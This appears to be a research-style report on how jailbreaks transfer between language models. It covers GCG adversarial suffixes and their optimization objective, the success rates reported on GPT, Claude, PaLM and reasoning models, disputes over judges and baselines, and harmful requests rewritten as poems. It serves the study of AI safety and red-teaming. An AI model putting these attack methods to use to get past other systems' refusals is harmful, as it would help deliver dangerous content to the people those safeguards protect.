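# Transfer of adversarial prompts between language models, and the comparison with software monoculture

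## Background: refusals, jailbreaks and flaws shared by many systems

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks written for one model also work on models from other companies, including models whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer. Transfer matters for security because a developer can examine its own model carefully and still face an attack that somebody found on another model. It can also be compared to the way one flaw in a popular software library can expose thousands of unrelated products at once.

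### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ given the $n$ tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

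$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

To produce an answer, the program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, usually billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That text contains a good deal of objectionable material, as Zou and colleagues point out, and a pretrained model can continue it as readily as anything else. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers, which turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions.

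Preference optimization uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. People or another AI system judge which of several answers to the same question is better, and developers train the model to make the preferred kind more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a separate scoring model to human judgments and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Safety training mostly relies on these methods. Developers include harmful requests in the training data, with a refusal as the correct or preferred answer.

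Training makes the model far more likely to begin with a refusal than with a compliant answer when a request resembles the harmful ones it was trained on. This is a learned tendency whose strength varies with the model and the wording, and no code in the model checks requests against a list and blocks them. Much of the knowledge needed to comply is still in the parameters, and anything a user adds to the prompt changes $x_{1:n}$ and every probability that follows.

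Models vary a lot in how firmly they refuse. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) attacked four fairly small, safety-trained models with program-generated prompts. Qwen-2.5-3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied much more often than Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and the other two fell in between. On the same model, the attacks also worked consistently better for some requests than for others.

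Developers also cannot prove that a model's tendency to refuse will hold. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove a system secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers adopt many protections because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Companies have responded by layering safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of defence in depth, which combines measures in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. If a prompt gets past a model's refusals, a filter on the input or output may therefore still stop it. This matters when interpreting experiments, because a test on a downloaded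 model usually measures refusal alone, while a test on a commercial service measures whatever layers the company had active at the time.

### The terms of an attack

An adversarial prompt is any input, such as a jailbreak, that a person or program has designed to make a model misbehave. An adversarial suffix is a short string, often unreadable, that a search program finds and an attacker adds to the end of a request. The attacker builds a prompt against one model, called the source model, and then tries it on another, called the target model. The prompt transfers if it succeeds on the target model.

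Source models are usually open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which shows them little besides the model's answers. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Ball and colleagues define it for a suffix $s$ as

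$$\mathrm{ASR}(s)=\frac{n^{s}_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n^{s}_{\text{total}}}$$

that is, the number of requests for which adding the suffix produced a harmful answer, divided by the number of requests they tried. The formula is simple, but somebody has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. Ball and colleagues used 100 harmful questions from a public test set, JailbreakBench, and had another language model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, judge the replies. When they checked the judge against human readers, the two agreed in 98.65% of cases. Not every study has such a check, and two papers with different judges can report quite different rates for the same behaviour.

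Models answer some harmful requests with no attack at all, and this baseline affects how successful an attack appears. Ball and colleagues excluded such requests when they charted how far attacks spread. If a study includes them, part of an attack's apparent success comes from requests the target would have answered anyway.

### Transfer began with image classifiers

The phenomenon is older than chatbots. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture, and by the early 2010s the best ones were neural networks. Researchers found that they could change the label by altering the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and they called the altered picture an adversarial example. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, credits Szegedy and colleagues with observing in 2013 that an alteration made for one network often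 fooled another. The second network could even have been trained on different pictures. This was surprising because networks with different training data end up with different parameters, so one might have expected them to make different mistakes.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often adversarial examples transfer between models. They divided a collection of handwritten digits into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on each set. They then made adversarial examples against every model and tested them on the others of its type. With logistic regression, a simple statistical method, more than 94% of the examples transferred, compared with at least 49% for deep neural networks.

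Even for images, transfer rates varied widely between different types of model. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no splits, mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of model the researchers had attacked to make them. The deep network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports similar variation across the field, where the share of adversarial examples that transfer can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

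To search for these alterations efficiently, an attacker must compute how the output changes as each pixel changes, which requires the model's parameters. A company that runs its classifier on its own servers does not share them. Transfer matters in practice because it lets the attacker search on a substitute model and then send the altered images to the real one.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) developed a way to use transfer to attack a remote classifier. They sent it a small number of inputs, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a local network to reproduce them. They chose the next inputs based on where the local network's output changed fastest, and repeated the cycle. They then made adversarial examples against the local network. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24%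 of them. When they used a logistic regression model as the local copy, classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples, after only 800 queries each.

The attacks behind these figures targeted models that the researchers had set up on their own accounts, not systems that a company was using to make decisions. Amazon's classifier got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong, and the attack changed pixel values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a much coarser change than the nearly invisible ones in the first studies. The demonstration still showed that keeping the parameters secret does not by itself keep an attacker out. Papernot and colleagues add that defences on the remote classifier had no effect on the local substitute, so the search could go ahead as if those defences did not exist.

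They explained this by the two models having similar decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. If two models' boundaries lie close together, an alteration that pushes a picture across one will also push it across the other. This also explains why, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* describes, an attacker who trains a substitute independently relies partly on luck, while one who trains it to mimic the target can improve the odds with more work.

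Models do not always have similar boundaries, though. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests the hypothesis that adversarial examples will transfer between any two models that do a task well and are individually easy to fool. On an altered version of the digit collection, adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, which shows that transfer also requires the two models to have weaknesses in common.

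An attacker targeting a language model often doesn't need to train an imitation of it, because capable open-weight models already exist and can be used to develop the attack. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes on open-weight models and then tried them on commercial chatbots.

### Universal prompts and transferable prompts

People often confuse universal prompts, which work on many requests, with transferable prompts, which work on many models. An attack can have either property without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

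The distinction, too, comes from images. Most early adversarial examples were alterations tailored to one picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for a single small pattern $v$ that an attacker could add to nearly any picture. For a classifier $\hat{k}$ and pictures $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, the pattern had to satisfy two conditions:

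$$\|v\|_p\leq\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\geq 1-\delta$$

The first condition keeps the pattern faint by holding its size below a limit $\xi$. The second requires it to change the label on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all pictures. The definition involves only one classifier, so the pattern doesn't have to work on other models. The researchers explicitly distinguished working across pictures from transferring between models, and measured both. The table shows the share of pictures whose label changed for four of the six networks they tested.

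| Pattern made for | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows universality, with each pattern fooling the network it was made for on roughly four pictures in five. The other cells show transfer, where the rates are all lower and vary much more. Patterns transfer between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 with little loss. Transfer also depends on direction. A pattern made for VGG-16 changes GoogLeNet's label on 56.5% of pictures, but one made for GoogLeNet changes VGG-16's label on only 39.2%. All of these networks learned the same task from the same picture collection, so the results are weak evidence about models with less in common.

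Researchers do not use the word "transfer" consistently. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that some adversarial patterns were called "universal" because they transfer across images, as opposed to models. Ball and colleagues also use "transfer" in both senses. Their intra-model transfer, where a suffix made for one request works on other requests to the same model, is what others call universality. Only their inter-model transfer involves a second model. A high "transfer rate" in this literature can therefore refer to either kind.

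The clearest case of jailbreaks that are universal but do not transfer comes from models that accept pictures as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models of this kind. They searched for images that would make a model answer harmful requests, and found one for every model they attacked. Each image worked across many different requests but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or the same image-processing component. Searching against eight models at once produced an image that jailbroke all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

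The researchers found that attacks transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from the same parameters and differed only in that one received additional training data, the attack raised the harmfulness score of the target's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Further training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had a score of about 40% after three passes, not far above the model's score of about 30% without any attack. The researchers got strong transfer to a target only when they attacked eight models very similar to it together, and this failed for one target that its developers had trained in two stages instead of one.

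Schaeffer and colleagues made a serious effort to find transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, which they contrast with the published successes for text. They do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Their result shows that an attack can work against one model on request after request without telling us whether it will work against another.

### Monoculture, and what the comparison would require

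In computing, monoculture means wide reliance on the same component, or on components so alike that one flaw affects many systems. The word comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of genetically similar ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library disclosed in 2014, is a standard example. Language models from different companies do not share a component in this way, since each has its own parameters. But they may still show correlated failure, meaning they fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two models each fail on 10% of a set of prompts and the failures are independent, about 1% of the prompts will break both. If the models have the same weak spots, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case every prompt in the set that breaks one model also breaks the other.

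The first question is how close real models come to the second situation, and answering it means counting how often prompts built against one model work on another. The next question is why they do. If the cause is common training data, or one company training its model on another's answers, developers could trace it and perhaps remove it. A weakness that comes with any model trained to follow instructions would be much harder to avoid. The third question is what this means for isolated pre-release testing, in which a developer tests one model before launch without using attacks or findings from other developers' models.

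## Machine-optimized suffixes: from open models to closed ones

Most measurements of transfer between text models concern adversarial suffixes found by a program on open-weight models. Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had limited success. That year, Zou and colleagues published the best-known method of searching for suffixes, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Their results on commercial chatbots made transfer a practical concern, and much of the later research tests those results, disputes them or tries to improve on the method.

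### What the search optimizes

A program that searches for a suffix needs a score to improve. Zou and colleagues saw two problems with using the probability that the model writes a particular harmful text. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be unlikely to give the one the attacker picked. That text would also fit only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many.

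They aimed instead at the first words of the reply. The program looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open with a phrase that accepts the request and restates it. If $x^{\star}$ is that opening, $H$ tokens long, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

This quantity, called the loss, is zero when the model is certain to produce the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. The loss doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. The researchers relied on the model to continue as it had started. This fits how language models produce text, since the model computes every later token from a text in which the assistant has already agreed to help.

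A suffix consists of whole tokens, so the program cannot adjust it by tiny amounts as it could a pixel. Instead, the program uses the model's parameters to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss, tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats the process.

To get a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues added up the loss over several harmful requests $r_j$ and several models $k$, and searched for one suffix $s$ that makes the total small:

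$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_{k}(r_j,s)$$

Summing over models favours suffixes that transfer. A suffix that works because of a peculiarity in one model's parameters lowers only that model's terms in the sum, so the program will select one that lowers every model's terms instead. Such a suffix has to exploit something the source models have in common, and if the target model has it too, the suffix will probably work there. Summing over requests likewise favours universal suffixes, which work across many requests.

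The sum covers only the source models, which limits the argument. If these models resemble one another more than they resemble the target, the program can find a weakness that only they share, as seems to have happened in the image experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues.

### The 2023 results

The method worked very well on the models used for the search. A single suffix made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, comply with 98 of 100 requests not used in the search. Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained model, complied with 84.

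For the transfer test, the researchers ran the search twice on two sizes of Vicuna together, which produced two suffixes. They made a third by adding two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model, to the search. They tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. Several open models not used in the search complied almost every time, although ChatGLM-6B complied much less often. The table shows the success rates on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

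| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

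In the last row, a request counts as a success if at least one suffix worked on it. The fourth suffix combined the other three.

These figures were striking because the researchers had found the suffixes without any access to the target models. Success rates also varied widely by target. The attacks almost always failed on Claude 2, but they worked for most requests on GPT-3.5 once the attacker had a few suffixes to try. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. One suffix from one search is too little to show that the extra source models caused either change, but it does suggest that searching on more models does not guarantee better transfer to a given target.

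The paper gives different success rates for the GPT models in different places. Its overview of the experiments gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 agree throughout. The table is the safest to cite because it specifies the number of requests and how successes were counted. The paper's headline rates all correspond to the table's last row, so a reader who takes them as the success rate of a single suffix will overestimate it, by nearly 40 percentage points for GPT-3.5.

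Zou and colleagues also tracked the success rate on closed models during a search. In the first half of the run the loss fell steeply and transfer improved, but in the second half the loss levelled off and transfer began to decline. They read this as a sign of overfitting, where a program fits details of its training examples that do not hold in general. Here the training examples would be the source models, and late in the search the program would be exploiting features of them that the targets do not share. A low loss on the source models is therefore a poor guide to success on other models.

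### A replication on thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how reliable this kind of transfer is. They use "universal" to mean working across models, which this report calls transfer. They repeated the search with three of the 2023 groups of source models, made three suffixes for each group, and tried them on 13 open models.

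They measured the gain over the baseline, that is, the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate without it, and set negative differences to zero:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big)$$

According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 study counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content. They also chose more varied requests, after noticing that 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb".

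Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes carried over to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but they failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, a model with no special protection. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean gain was zero. Developers had trained all three for safety with preference optimization, and the other models of that kind in the study resisted almost as well. These results are stronger evidence against transfer because Meade and colleagues tested the suffixes on the same requests they had used in the search, where success should come most easily.

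Meade and colleagues then searched for suffixes directly on the preference-optimized models, one at a time and in pairs, and again found no consistent transfer. Suffixes made for Llama2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or the other way round. But the search often failed to find a suffix that worked even on its source model, so there was no working attack to transfer. The suffixes made for Llama2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, and two of the three produced no harmful answers. The researchers stopped each search after at most 24 hours and acknowledge that some had not converged, but argue that an average attacker would have less computing power.

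The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues obtained rates similar to the 2023 ones on the open models they rechecked when they used the old judge and the original requests. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, again with the old judge, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They object to the claim that the method is reliable, by which they mean that most searches yield a good suffix and that the suffix works on most other models. They explicitly do not rule out suffixes that break preference-optimized models.

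An attacker who can run the search many times and keep the best suffix, however, does not need most searches to succeed. A developer who wants to know how exposed a model is should therefore also look at the best suffix. The average suffix is more informative about how much two models have in common. Much of the dispute over whether GCG suffixes "transfer" comes from using one number to measure both exposure and similarity.

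### What moves a transfer figure

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) show in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that the best suffixes can transfer much better than the average one. They ran separate searches for 50 harmful requests, each on a single open model, then tested every suffix on all 50 requests and on five models. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes worked broadly across requests and models. The researchers present this as a surprise in the attacker's favour, because a search on one model and one request sometimes yields a suffix that transfers well, without combining several models in the search.

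It also makes the 2024 result easier to understand. If one suffix in ten transfers broadly, a batch of three will include none that do about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). This is only an illustration, because the two studies searched for suffixes differently. But Meade and colleagues had three suffixes for each group of source models, so they could easily have missed the rare ones that transfer broadly.

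Huang and colleagues distinguish several ways to turn the same experiment into a percentage. Let $J(q_i,x_j)$ be 1 if suffix $x_j$ gets a harmful answer to request $q_i$ and 0 if it does not, with $N$ requests and $N$ suffixes. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}J(q_i,x_j)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best single}}=\max_{j}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}J(q_i,x_j)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}J(q_i,x_j)$$

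The first is the success rate an attacker can expect from a suffix picked at random. The second is the rate for the best single suffix across all requests, and the third is the rate when the attacker can try every suffix on every request. If two suffixes each work on a different half of the requests, the first two rates are 50% and the third is 100%.

The measured transfer rate can depend heavily on how suffixes are chosen and how many are tried. When Huang and colleagues used each suffix only on the request it was made for, the best transfer rate to Mistral-v0.2, an open model, was 22%. When they used the single best suffix on all 50 requests, the rate was 82%. Part of that rise comes from choosing and scoring the suffix on the same requests. In their tests on closed models, they scored suffixes on 50 new requests. There, the best plain GCG suffix from Llama 3 succeeded on GPT-3.5 for 20%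 of requests, while trying all 50 suffixes succeeded for 70%. On GPT-4o, both rates were 2%. Extra attempts can greatly raise a modest success rate, but they help little when the suffixes have almost no effect on the target model.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt gives an attack more chances to succeed, just as trying extra suffixes does, but it is easier to overlook. Commercial services usually add some randomness to their answers, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. Zou and colleagues turned this randomness off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. For PaLM-2 they left it on, checked eight answers to each prompt, and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If each answer had the same independent chance of being harmful, a chance of just under 5% would be enough to produce the 31.7% success rate in their table. In the row that counts a success with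 any of four suffixes, the attack had up to 32 chances per request against PaLM-2 and four against GPT-4. The PaLM-2 results therefore assume a more persistent attacker than the OpenAI and Anthropic results do.

The measured success rate depends as much on the judge as on how successes are counted. A check for refusal phrases treats a muddled or irrelevant reply as a success, and unreadable suffixes tend to produce muddled replies. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), compared several automatic judges with human readers. The attack success rate measured by Llama-Guard differed from the human one by 8.33 percentage points, and the rate measured by a language model asked only for a yes or no differed by 11.66. A group of models that together examined each reply from different angles came within 0.34 points, but cost much more to run.

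Xu and colleagues found that judges that disagreed with people had often relied on superficial signs, such as an agreeable opening phrase. GCG optimizes its suffixes to produce exactly such an opening, so a weak judge may count a suffix as successful when the rest of the reply is harmless. Judges can also miss successful attacks. Huang and colleagues found that their judge overlooked harmful answers in foreign languages or in computer code, and missed two to three times as many successes of their own attack as of the older ones. Meade and colleagues note that Llama-Guard decides only whether an answer is harmful, so even a correct verdict does not show whether the answer is relevant or useful to the person who asked.

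The baseline matters most for weakly protected models. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests in the 2023 study without an attack, so the Vicuna suffix added 26.5 points to reach 34.5%. Koala-7B, an open model in the 2024 study, gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests in one test set without any suffix, so a raw success rate of 40% on that set would mean the attack had added only 8 points. Subtracting the baseline corrects for this, but setting negative differences to zero hides the cases where a suffix made a model refuse more often.

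A low success rate on a closed service, however it is calculated, does not show that the model itself would have refused. Meade and colleagues gave their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 little weight for this reason. Besides filtering inputs and outputs, the company may add instructions that the researcher cannot see, and may have changed the model to block a published attack without telling anyone. Such a change is plausible here because Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing them. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 service rejected some prompts before they reached the model, probably because of an input filter.

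The success of a search also depends on luck. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a slightly modified GCG three times on Llama-3-8B and tested the suffixes on 200 requests. The mean success rate was 46.8% on GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points, and 31.5% on the source model itself, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. Two teams that each run the same procedure once can therefore publish very different numbers without either making a mistake.

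### The record since 2024

The table below brings together the results for plain or nearly plain GCG on the two closed models that several teams tested.

| Study | Source models | What the rate counts | Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | Better of two suffixes | Refusal phrases | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes | Refusal phrases | 86.6% | 46.9% |
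| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Mean of three suffixes | Trained classifier | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Mean of three suffixes | Trained classifier | 57.3% | 6.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 | Best single suffix of 50 | Llama Guard 2 | 20% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 proved vulnerable in every study, regardless of the source model or judge. The rates for GPT-4 are high only in 2023. Later teams used stricter judges and other source models, and the version of GPT-4 also changed. Zou and colleagues tested the March 2023 version, while Yang and colleagues tested one from November 2023. Vicuna may also have been an unusually good source for attacks on OpenAI's models, because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. But this cannot explain why Meade and colleagues found little transfer to GPT-4, because they also searched for suffixes on Vicuna. Either a change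 at OpenAI or bad luck with a handful of suffixes would explain their result, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

Yang and colleagues have since improved the search by changing its objective. They argue that the original objective is stricter than a jailbreak requires, which steers the search towards suffixes that work on only one model. With the new objective, their average success rate over seven target models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Much of that average comes from weakly protected models. The rate reached 87.5% on Qwen2-7B and 88.2% on Vicuna, but only 21.0% on Llama-2-7B and 10.7% on Gemma-7B. On GPT-4 it rose from 5.8% to 13.5%, so the attack still failed on most requests.

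Huang and colleagues obtained much higher rates on closed models. They changed the objective so that the search also suppresses the model's refusal direction, the internal signal that goes with refusing. They tried this with plain GCG, which starts from meaningless tokens, and with AutoDAN, which starts from human-written text. All the searches ran on Llama 3, and the rates are for the best single suffix on 50 new requests.

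| Search | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with the new objective | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with the new objective | 90% | 52% | 76% |

The new objective helped in every case, but on GPT-4o the human-written start made the larger difference. The human-written start alone raised the rate from 2% to 56%, while the new objective alone raised it to 22%. On GPT-4, the new objective had the larger effect, with a rate of 30% alone compared with 14% for the human-written start alone. The paper's headline rates all come from the last row, so they are evidence about a method that combines machine search with human writing. Huang and colleagues say this too, and describe only the GCG version as fully automatic.

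The same caution applies to their results on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The mixed method succeeded for 54% of requests on o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. When the researchers tried all 50 suffixes on each request, the rates were between 78% and 100%. They conclude that better reasoning does little to protect a model against such attacks. However, on o3-mini, the only reasoning model for which they report results with the purely mechanical method, plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 failed on every request, even when all 50 were tried.

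They repeated some of these tests with the same suffixes on 200 requests from HarmBench, a different public collection, and used HarmBench's own judge. The rate fell from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o, from 52% to 26% on GPT-4, and from 54% to 43% on o1-mini. Some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar requests and some from the new judge, but the two effects can't be separated because both changed together.

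The most recent broad comparison, by Xu and colleagues, dates from May 2026. It covers 13 attacks, most of them readable prompts, and does not include GCG. The researchers built each attack on four source models and tried it on three open ones, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Besides the success rate on the target, which they write as $\eta$, they report a transfer ratio

$$\gamma=\frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

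where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the source. A ratio of 1 means that the attack works as well on the target as on the model it was made for, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it loses half of its power on the way.

An attack called LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success rate on the target models, at 43.42%. Of the leading attacks, it is the most similar to GCG, since it combines a prompt written in words with a search for tokens. Its average transfer ratio was only 0.46, so it lost more than half of its success rate between source and target, but it still came first because its success rate on the source models was so high. PAP, which relies on persuasion, reached 35.83% with a ratio of 0.90. At the other end of the list, CipherChat, which encodes requests, reached 3.73% with a ratio of 0.14.

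An attack can have a high ratio and still rarely transfer. DrAttack had the highest ratio, 2.62, but succeeded on just 11.42% of its transfer attempts. A ratio above 1 means that the prompts worked better on the target than on the source. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model is better protected, so that a prompt which fails there can still get past weaker safeguards elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of their sources, and DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests when used on it directly. Dividing by such a small number gives a high ratio even when success on another model is modest. In the results of Yang and colleagues, suffixes also worked better on the target, with success rates of 46.8% on GPT-3.5 and 31.5% on the source, a ratio of about 1.5.

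The 43% also doesn't measure transfer from open models to closed ones, because all three targets were open. When Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Adaptive directly against closed models, it succeeded on 95% of requests for GPT-3.5, 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none for o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max. Other attacks did succeed against these newer models. For example, ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a harmless task, succeeded on 68.5% of requests for o1-mini and 79.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every closed model in these studies dates from early 2025 or before. The figures from 2023 and 2024 are best read as history, and the later ones may not hold for the models that companies offer in late 2026.

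## Plain-language prompts that work on several developers' models

Many jailbreaks are ordinary, readable text that presents a forbidden request as something else, such as fiction, scholarship or an official instruction. An attacker can find one that works on several companies' models without a search program or access to a model's parameters. Both people and language models write them. They succeed widely enough that CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has issued a notice about jailbreaks affecting several vendors.

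### Harmful requests rewritten as verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would still refuse harmful requests written as poems. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with an explicit request for help with something dangerous, such as a weapon or a cyberattack. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, with default safety settings and no follow-up messages. On average, the models gave an unsafe answer to 62% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave none.

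The paper's tables give no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is hard to say how much of the 62% is due to the verse. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) compares the two forms on one open model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of 20 prompts in verse and 6 of 20 in prose. In a much larger set, it gave unsafe answers to 563 of 1,200 prompts in verse and 125 of 1,197 in prose.

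Bisconti and colleagues ran a larger experiment that compared prose with verse. They took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public test set from the industry group MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem in a single step. They sent both versions to all 25 models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse, with large differences between companies.

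| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.32% | 62.20% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

The rate of unsafe answers rose with verse for 24 of the 25 models, though for some only slightly, as with GPT-5-nano, which went from 0.82% to 1.47%. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 2.27% to 0.60%. The hand-written poems had more success against some well-protected models. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of them, compared with 5.45% of the automatically generated ones. However, the two sets contained different requests, so better writing may not be the reason.

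Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers report strong agreement with human raters on a sample of 600 answers. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the automatic poems. The figures for individual models are therefore less certain than the overall rise, which is far too large for a few biased verdicts to explain.

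Styles other than verse also work. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, rewrote AILuminate requests in five other literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones 36.83% to 64.68%, depending on the style. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 16.73%, but OpenAI's gave unsafe answers to about 42% of the rewritten requests. The prompts also gave the model an interpretive task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, it shows that a developer's models can resist one kind of disguise and be vulnerable to another.

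### A common weakness is not yet transfer from a source

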